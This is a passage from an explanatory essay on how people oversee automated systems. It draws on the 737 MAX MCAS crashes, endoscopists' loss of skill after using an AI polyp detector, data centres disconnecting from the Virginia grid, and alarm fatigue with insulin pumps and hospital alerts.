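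The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example. The US National Transportation Safety Board helped investigate both fatal crashes, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, worked. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when it was already high relative to the airflow. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed that the angle between the wing and the airflow had passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

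On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down and the crew raised it again. Later in the flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

The manual left out MCAS, and the aircraft had no working alert for when its two angle sensors disagreed. That alert would have pointed to the source of the trouble.

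The crew did get other warnings. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off during takeoff. Alerts also showed that the left and right readings for speed and altitude disagreed. The same bad sensor caused all of these warnings, but none of them indicated that a system the pilots had never heard of was moving the stabiliser. More alerts of the same sort would probably have made things worse.

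Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem when the trim wheel turned, the nose dropped and the controls got heavier, and would then follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the tests didn't reproduce the faulty sensor, so the test pilots experienced neither the stick shaker nor the disagreement alerts. The NTSB found that the crews of both accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight before the first crash, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It also criticised the US aviation regulator's guidance for allowing manufacturers to rely on such assumptions without clear direction about multiple alerts.

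The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could survive without knowing about MCAS. A different crew was flying the same plane with the same sensor fault, and it behaved the same way. They noticed that the plane was repeatedly trimming itself nose down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew finished the flight using manual trim. Knowing about MCAS would have made the problem much easier to diagnose.

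Knowing about the system was not always enough, either. The first accident had made MCAS widely known by March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the plane was already badly out of trim, and at that speed the forces on the tail were too great for the hand-turned trim wheel. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS moved the nose down again. The crew needed a way to regain control at that speed, and a display could not provide one.

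Indonesia's investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on more than missing information. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), their final report listed nine contributing factors. These included faulty design, poor pilot performance and lapses in maintenance, as summarised in AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019). Someone had fitted a miscalibrated sensor without detecting the error, and the records of the previous flight's problems were incomplete. So the crew of the fatal flight lacked information from the previous crew as well as from Boeing. A complete log of automatic trim movements might have helped if the next crew and the mechanics had been required to read it before departure.

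### Why supervisors lose practice

Suppose that an operator sees the fault in good time and understands it. They still have to be able to fly the plane or run the plant by hand, and Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice this requires. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Physical skills get worse when people don't use them, especially the judgement of how hard to push and when.
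2. An operator who supervises an automated process seldom uses those skills.
3. So an operator with years of experience may have become an inexperienced one by the time they take over.
4. They take over mostly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Poor skill also makes the fault harder to diagnose. If the process starts to swing back and forth after the operator takes over, the cause may be the original fault or the operator's overcorrection, and a better display of the process isn't enough to tell which.

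Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge points out that people retrieve what they know more efficiently when they use it often. Operators also need time to build a mental picture of what the process is currently doing. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A good status display can help them understand the situation faster, but they still have to look at it and think.

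Operators may well not look at a display of the autopilot's effort. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. She notes that making operators write down the readings, a traditional remedy, doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the display shows nothing interesting for a year, nobody will be looking at it on the day it matters, so an unusual value has to trigger a signal.

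Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. In plants where this is impractical, they need practice in a simulator. They can learn how a process behaves from a simple simulator, but need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should also practise general ways of solving problems. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

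Most of this is argument and observation from industry, and step 2 isn't true everywhere. Bainbridge says that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. Her point about later generations has probably held up best. In 1983 many supervisors had once done the work by hand, and she worried that automated systems were relying on skills that later supervisors would never acquire.

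### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence on whether working with AI makes people worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After that, examinations were done with the AI on or off depending on the date. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after (95 percent confidence interval for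 the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The AI marked suspected polyps on the screen, where the doctor could see them, so hidden adjustments cannot explain the fall. If the fall was a real loss of skill, then people can lose skill even when using a completely visible system.

AI may not have caused the fall, because the study was observational and the doctors' working conditions changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might be responsible. The centres with the highest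 rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The examinations with AI are also hard to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3 percent, better than the unaided rate at the time but below the rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors' unaided work had got worse, and that randomised trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had weakened. But something else about those three months could have lowered detection with and without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking. They also found no significant change in the average number of adenomas per examination or in the number of advanced adenomas.

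The study doesn't fit Bainbridge's argument well either. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and only a few months had passed. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find polyps that quickly while practising all the time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A letter published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they had AI assistance. Perhaps they had begun to wait for the AI's marks. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

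A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's before-and-after difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors.

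Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, so the effect could be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also may never have relied much on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The trial also used a different AI system and a different measure, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

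A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is evidence against the idea that switching causes the problem. Doctors in the study worked both with and without AI from 2021 to 2023, and their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with good detection rates seemed to improve. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura's team concluded that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, similarly finds that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

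So the fall from 28 to 22 percent is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it isn't yet enough to conclude that AI generally ruins their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. Separate measurement seems to me the safer choice, since the Polish doctors did plenty of work without AI and it evidently didn't prevent the fall.

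### Effort, margin and manual practice

An effort display shows how hard the automation is working, and a margin display shows how much correction it has left. In the invented example above, one is always 100 minus the other, so the two displays give almost the same information. An effort alert at 30 units would go off at minute 15 and leave the crew 35 minutes. A margin alert at 20 units remaining would go off at minute 40 and leave them ten.

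A margin display is more useful than an effort display when the limit changes. A plane's control surfaces have less effect at low speed. Suppose the plane slows down at minute 25, when the autopilot is applying 50 units, and the most it can apply drops from 100 to 60. An effort display would still read 50, but the margin has dropped from 50 to 10. If the effort keeps rising by 2 units a minute, the autopilot will reach its limit in five minutes. A margin display would show this, preferably as time remaining so that the pilot doesn't have to convert units.

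Effort is better for catching a fault early. A correction of 30 units leaves a comfortable margin of 70, but if the autopilot normally needs 5, something has probably changed. Deciding what is normal is difficult because an autopilot works harder in rough air. A fixed threshold would produce false alarms, and one that adapts too readily would rise along with a slow leak and fail to flag it. Norman's comparison with when the crew switched the autopilot on avoids the second problem, as long as the fault began after that.

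Effort and margin displays are of little use if the operator doesn't know which system is acting. For MCAS, an effort display would have needed to name the system, count its nose-down movements and show which sensor it was using. A margin display that relied on the faulty sensor could also have been wrong.

Scheduled manual work gives operators practice at taking over, and sometimes it also reveals a hidden fault, as when the captain in Norman's case had the autopilot disconnected. But patients examined with the AI off lose whatever benefit it offers, and pilots can't rely on real engine failures for practice. Routine practice may also do little to prepare operators for several alarms going off together, so simulator sessions should include the false and conflicting signals that Boeing's tests left out.

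For most systems that a person may have to take over, it makes sense to show the margin continuously and to send an event notice when effort is unusual for the conditions. The provider should test whether operators can take over in the time the notice gives them, and use the results to decide how much practice they need. Operators who fail because they didn't understand what was happening need a better display, while those who understood but still couldn't take over need practice or better controls.

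Some failures happen too fast for an operator to spot the trouble and take over. When equipment acts within seconds, as a data centre's protective equipment may when disconnecting from the grid, the operator needs to know beforehand what it will do. For processes that can fail this fast, Bainbridge advises making the automatic response reliable, whatever that costs. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built.

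## Telling grid operators how data centres will protect themselves

Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid after a fault and switched to their own backup power. This kept their computers running, so the equipment worked as intended for its owners. But grid operators lost at least 1,500 MW of demand each time, without warning. When that much demand suddenly disappears, the grid briefly has too much power, so its frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

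The equipment that disconnected the data centres used conventional protection logic, such as voltage thresholds and counters, not AI. As with Apple's 2017 slowdown, the rules were fixed, so the owners could have disclosed them exactly. If a controller learned for itself when to disconnect, the grid operator would have to rely more on tests.

### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, investigated and described what followed in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025).

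The line's protection cut it off within 42 milliseconds and then reconnected it automatically, in case the fault had gone. Engineers call this reclosing, and it makes sense because many faults are brief. This one was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The utility had set each end of the line to try three times. The two ends made their first attempts together, so there were six dips in all:

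| Dip | Event on the line | Seconds after first dip | Length (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reconnect | 0.53 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | End A reconnects | 15.86 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | End B reconnects | 21.28 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | End A reconnects | 76.25 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | End B reconnects | 81.67 | 59 | 2 |

Data centres get through a voltage dip with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Most types run the computers from batteries and go back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone usually has to switch them back by hand. Some data centres also count the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it manually. This is presumably because repeated dips are a sign that the grid is in trouble.

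The third dip came less than 16 seconds after the first, so it triggered the counters. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, although the six dips together lasted only a third of a second.

The counters in effect counted one broken part as three separate problems. A small change by either the data centres or the utility would probably have prevented most of the loss. No minute contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would never have triggered. The utility could also have waited longer before its second round of attempts, though that would keep the line out of service for longer whenever a fault was brief. But neither side could coordinate its settings with the other's without knowing what they were.

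The grid's measurements didn't reveal the counters, even afterwards. *Data Center Event*, a NERC slide deck (Bauer, 2025), shows that the investigators were puzzled when the load didn't come back. They learned about the counters in a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. The loss was spread over about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, and none of them lost more than 85 MW, so no single site would have stood out as a danger.

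Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but was giving his own views, argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (POWER Magazine, 2026) that no individual setting was wrong. A data centre loses almost nothing by switching to batteries, and may lose a great deal if its computers go down. But companies copied the same designs across campuses, so thousands of devices reacted alike. The equipment also kept everything looking normal to the people inside, like the autopilot that silently offset a fuel leak.

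### The larger event of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m. According to PJM, which runs the grid in a large region that includes Virginia, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand in PJM's region fell almost 4 percent, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. This drop of about 3,800 MW is slightly less than the two losses combined, perhaps because some demand had already returned.

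The data centres in the second loss had stayed connected through the original fault, and disconnected because of what other data centres did. Predicting that requires the settings of all the large sites in the area, so it isn't enough for each owner to study its own building.

PJM cut generation quickly and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when NERC's standards allow 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability. Still, the event was more than twice the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025. PJM (2026) reported that September that David Souder, one of its executives, had called this way of operating "unsustainable". PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing facilities and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

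Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres in the 2026 event were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Savalia says that the 2024 event was caused by a lack of coordination and that the equipment was not too sensitive. Each has a point about the event he was discussing. In 2024 most of the load that was eventually lost had stayed on the grid, or come straight back, after the first two dips. In 2026 nearly 3,000 MW disconnected after a single fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally, and coordinating dip counters with reclosing would do little to prevent that.

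### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

Disconnections can end much worse than they did in Virginia. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened an expert panel, whose findings appear in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected or rapidly reduced their output. Voltage rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade, so Spain's grid was losing supply, unlike Virginia's, which had lost demand and had power to spare.

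Small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, are especially hard for a grid operator to observe because it usually has no live reading from each roof. If the panels' own protection switches them off, the houses below start drawing power from the grid, and the operator sees what looks like a rise in demand. In Spain, small generators were at most one of many causes, but the investigating panel examined generators' protection settings and recommended better monitoring and closer data sharing among the companies that use and run the grid.

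### What operators need beforehand

A notice sent at the start of either Virginia event would have been useless, because the equipment acts faster than anyone can read. In 2024, most of the load stayed connected until the third dip, but a message after the second would still have given operators only about 15 seconds to identify the line and stop it from reconnecting. Automatic equipment could have done that in time only if engineers had already known about the counters and built a link to them.

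Messages become useful once the data centres are on backup power, because operators then need to know how much demand will return and when. A large load that returns all at once can unbalance the grid again. NERC's 2025 review recommends agreeing in advance on how fast large sites may reconnect.

Grid operators need the rest of the information before the fault. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, lists what grid companies should collect from data centres: UPS settings, the voltages and frequencies at which protective devices act, when and at what voltage the site will reconnect, and how quickly its demand can rise or fall.

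Planners then put these settings into a model of the grid and simulate faults. They could find, for example, that one group of data centres would drive up the voltage and cause another group to disconnect. But if they simulate only a single dip, a site with a dip counter may appear to return to the grid almost at once. To see the counter's effect, they have to simulate the utility's whole reclosing sequence.

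Tests are necessary because a building may not behave as its documents describe. NERC wants grid companies to test sites at full load and no load and, where possible, to raise and lower the voltage by at least 10 percent with the computers installed and running. It also wants fault recorders at data centres so that engineers can compare the model with what happened. A change of settings, or a switch from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should prompt a new review because old test results may no longer apply.

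Planners also need a rule for sites whose settings they don't know. Savalia reports that ERCOT, Texas's grid operator, suggests assuming that such a site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not return during the simulation. All six dips in 2024 met that condition. An owner that can prove its site does better gets a more favourable model. This seems a good arrangement because it protects the grid when owners don't disclose their settings and gives most owners a reason to disclose them.

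### From a voluntary alert to binding rules

NERC's May alert went to grid companies, which had to report their progress by 3 August, but neither they nor the data centres faced penalties for ignoring its recommendations. On 16 July, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, decided that voluntary timelines weren't enough. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by 31 December 2026. FERC also expects rules for registering data centres by then and wants a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

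The first standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to computing facilities of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported on 2 December that NERC and PJM had submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

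Many of the sites involved in the 2024 event could fall outside the standards if NERC applies the 50 MW threshold to each connection point separately, rather than adding up those on the same campus. About 60 connection points lost 1,500 MW in that event, an average of 25 MW each, and one campus can have several. The draft registration criteria that NERC described in May started at 20 MW.

PJM expects NERC to set minimum requirements for "ride-through" (staying connected through a disturbance) in 2027, not in its first standards. PJM's own proposal, which PJM (2026) described on 16 November, would require ride-through from computing facilities of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year. Texas's ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026.

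If PJM had known every setting in July 2026, it could have predicted the loss and prepared for it, or limited new connections in the area, but the data centres would still have disconnected. A ride-through rule addresses this by requiring sites to stay connected during disturbances up to a set severity. Operators still need the settings to check that sites comply and to know what will happen in more severe disturbances.

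### Cost, confidentiality and security

Savalia acknowledges that while some data centres can comply by adjusting a setting, others need new firmware from a vendor or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. Most of these difficulties come from changing how a site behaves. Disclosing its current settings is much easier if the owner knows them, but the owner may not when the vendor has programmed the UPS. Testing is harder, and owners have good reason to be nervous about changing the voltage while their computers are running. NERC allows other ways to verify a site's behaviour if such tests aren't feasible.

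The costs are also a reason to make disclosure compulsory. Each owner pays for its own tests and recorders, but everyone on the grid benefits. Since no connection point lost more than 85 MW in 2024, an owner could reasonably think its cooperation would make little difference.

Confidentiality is a fair concern, because the information requested in the alert includes a site's planned growth and whether it will be used for AI training, as well as its protection settings. Competitors would like to know these plans, but they don't need to see any of the information. The planner can combine the settings of different sites without showing one owner's data to another. NERC's rules protect confidential information, and its report to FERC on the grid companies' responses is anonymised.

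A detailed list of settings could also help someone attack the grid. NERC has already published the typical rule of three dips in a minute. An attacker would still have to cause the dips, but a list of sites and thresholds would show where dips would do the most damage. Such a list should go only to people who plan and run the grid or investigate its failures. Operators need it because a dangerous setting kept secret stays in place for the next ordinary fault, whereas an operator who knows about it can ask the owner to change it. Savalia's request that utilities publish how they reclose the lines feeding data centres carries a similar risk, and utilities could meet most of the need by telling only the customers on those lines.

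## Keeping notices few enough to be read

Virginia's grid operators dealt with three large disconnections in two years, but an automated insulin pump can change its wearer's dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Nobody could keep up with a message about each change, and someone who tried would probably miss the one that mattered.

### The five-minute loop

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. With too little insulin, glucose stays high and damages the body over time. With too much, glucose can fall so low that the person becomes confused or passes out. An automated insulin delivery system tries to prevent both, using a glucose sensor, a pump and software that links them:

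1. The sensor measures glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The software forecasts where glucose is heading. In Tandem's Control-IQ+ system, the forecast looks 30 minutes ahead, according to Dexcom, which makes a compatible sensor.
3. The pump increases, reduces or suspends the steady background dose. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*, it can also give a correction dose when it predicts that glucose will rise above a set level.
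4. Five minutes later, the loop starts again with a new reading.

Suppose the sensor reads 120 mg/dL, a healthy value, but glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. A straight-line forecast puts it at 60 in half an hour. That is below 70, the usual cut-off for a low, so the pump suspends the background insulin dose. If glucose then levels off at 85, the wearer may never know that the pump suspended the dose. The pump doesn't need AI to do this, but one that used AI for its forecasts would raise the same problem.

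Current pumps make most of these changes silently, but a wearer can look them up. According to the *OmniPod 5 Technical User Manual*, the system records the automated dose and the glucose reading every five minutes. Its home screen shows a glucose graph with some information about insulin delivery. A coloured label shows whether the pump is in its normal automated mode or a limited one, and a history screen lists automated events. Tandem Diabetes Care puts icons for insulin adjustments on its pump's home screen.

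Other events need the wearer's attention. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) sorts them into hazard alarms, advisory alarms, action items and reminders.

### Alarms that wearers ignore

Automated insulin delivery systems sound frequent alarms even though they make routine changes without notifying the user. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Of the 515 who used automated insulin delivery, 49 percent had alarms several times a day, compared with 32 percent of those who used only a glucose sensor. In the automated group, 36 percent (187 people) often or always ignored alarms, compared with 20 percent of the sensor-only group. Still, 60 percent of the automated group found alarms often or always helpful.

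More automation means more alarms, partly because the pump and the sensor each have their own. A blockage can set off the pump's alarm, and sleeping on the sensor can cause a false low reading. One real fall in glucose may set off alarms on the pump, the phone and the watch, and the wearer may have to dismiss each one separately. Some systems also notify the wearer of each automatic correction dose.

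Only 18 percent of the people invited to take the survey did so, and those who found alarms annoying may have been more likely to respond. Everett and colleagues relied on what people reported and didn't check the devices' records.

Some people give up the devices altogether. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a 2025 review of research on children and adolescents, cites a study in which half of former sensor users said they quit because of too many alarms. It also lists alarms among the reasons young people stopped using automated insulin delivery. In another survey, about a quarter of parents and caregivers said they didn't respond when alarms went off repeatedly. The review presents continued use as depending on trust in the device. These figures don't show how many people quit overall, but anyone who quits loses the protection, which is a strong reason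 to send fewer messages.

### What causes alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who receive too many alerts, most of them unimportant, respond more slowly or not at all. Much of the research comes from intensive care. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing.

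Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days, a total of 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 percent were false. A single patient accounted for 45 percent of the alarms they checked, so the false-alarm rate could easily be different in another month.

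The causes are probably more typical than the exact percentage. Some alarms were false because a harmless activity, such as brushing teeth, disturbed the signal. Others came from settings that didn't suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised it, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

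Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes lethal heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each attack. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, but all 12 were life-threatening, so switching the alarm off would have been unsafe.

Better settings can remove many alarms without that risk. In the one unit that monitored a sign of poor blood supply to the heart, 91 percent of the alarms for it ended within a minute. The sign is evidence of poor supply only if it lasts at least a minute, so a short delay would have prevented nearly all of these alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review from August 2026, cites a US study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15 percent cut alarms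 that needed no action by 43 percent, without compromising safety. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted limits more often and responded faster.

Getting people to trust alarms again is harder. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) studied two Israeli intensive care units that trained nurses to set alarm limits, which had been the doctors' job. Observers counted any visible reaction to an alarm, even a glance. In the children's unit, staff reacted to 65 percent of alarms before the change and 69 percent after it. In the adult unit, they reacted to 50 percent both times, even though the researchers had left out alarms they judged irrelevant. The study had no control group, so the small improvement may have had another cause.

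*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and concluded that some measures may help, but it is unclear which work best or whether the benefits last. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, and that evidence is lacking on exactly how it grows with the number of alarms.

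### Why a good filter can still send mostly useless notices

Because important adjustments are rare, a filter meant to send notices only for those adjustments can still send mostly useless ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 adjustments a day and 10 of them matter. A filter that catches 90 percent of the important adjustments and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would send 9 useful notices and about 200 useless ones, so only about 4 percent of the notices would be useful.

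In general, if *p* is the share of adjustments that matter, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then the share of notices that matter is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* has to be tiny too. The table shows what happens when the provider changes the filter:

| Important adjustments caught | Others wrongly flagged | Notices a day | Notices that matter | Share that matter |
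|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| 100% | 2% | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 16 | 6 | 38% |

Catching every important adjustment barely raises the share of notices that matter, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent raises it to about 47 percent. Together, about 35 insulin pumps make 10,000 decisions a day. The first filter would send each wearer six notices a day, nearly all of them useless, while the third would send about one every two days, and almost half would be worth reading.

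A stricter filter usually misses more of the important adjustments, as in the last row, but it can still be the better choice. If people read only a third of the notices from the first filter, they see 3 of the 10 important adjustments. If they read nine in ten of the notices from the last filter, they see 5. These reading rates are invented, and a provider would have to measure its own.

The provider also has to test the filter on a realistic mix of adjustments. In a test sample where half of the adjustments matter, 98 percent of the first filter's notices would be useful, compared with 4 percent in daily use.

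### Harm from acting on an alert

Too many alerts can harm people by leading them to ignore an important one. Acting on an alert can also harm people, and sending fewer alerts doesn't make the remaining ones safer to act on.

Insulin pumps may cause both kinds of harm. In Everett and colleagues' survey, 34 percent of people with automated delivery said they often or always overcorrected low glucose after an alert, for instance by eating when they could have adjusted their insulin. Among people with only a sensor, 26 percent said this. Perhaps some wearers eat their usual amount of sugar without realising that the pump has already held back insulin. The survey didn't test this, but if it's true, a low-glucose alarm should show what the pump has already done.

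A large hospital trial shows how hard it can be to find out why an alert does harm. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up in six US hospitals. Software that didn't use AI applied a fixed rule to blood tests to detect a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. It then randomly assigned 6,030 patients to usual care or to an alert that appeared when doctors and other prescribers opened the patient's record. Overall, the alert made no clear difference. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the alert group and 20.9 percent of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury.

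But in the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6 percent of the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of the usual-care group. In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. This makes the finding less reliable, and they call it hypothesis-generating. But the death rate under usual care matched the rate at the non-teaching hospitals before the trial, so an unusually healthy comparison group probably doesn't explain the finding.

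Alarm fatigue doesn't seem to explain the extra deaths, because accounting for the number of other alerts staff received didn't change the result. Wilson and colleagues also suspected that doctors were giving too much intravenous fluid, since they ordered it more often in the alert group, but that didn't explain the deaths either. The remaining suggestions are that the pop-up distracted staff from more important care or pushed them to intervene when they should have left the patient alone.

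*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, including this trial, with 41,837 patients in total. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (risk ratio 0.96, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Dialysis was 16 percent more common with alerts, though the evidence for this was very weak and some of the extra dialysis may have been necessary. In studies where the alert came with advice on care, the kidney injury was 15 percent less likely to get worse. Telling doctors what to do next seems more useful than only naming the problem.

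A provider therefore can't judge a notice by whether people respond to it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 13 randomised trials of prescribing alerts. Eight found better prescribing, but ten didn't report what happened to the patients. The people who run alert systems may not be looking for effects on patients. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to safety events, while clinicians wanted it to improve care.

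### How process plants limit alarms

There are written limits on alarms in refineries and chemical plants. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA (2024) is the fourth edition of that guide. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, lists the European version of IEC 62682 as good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

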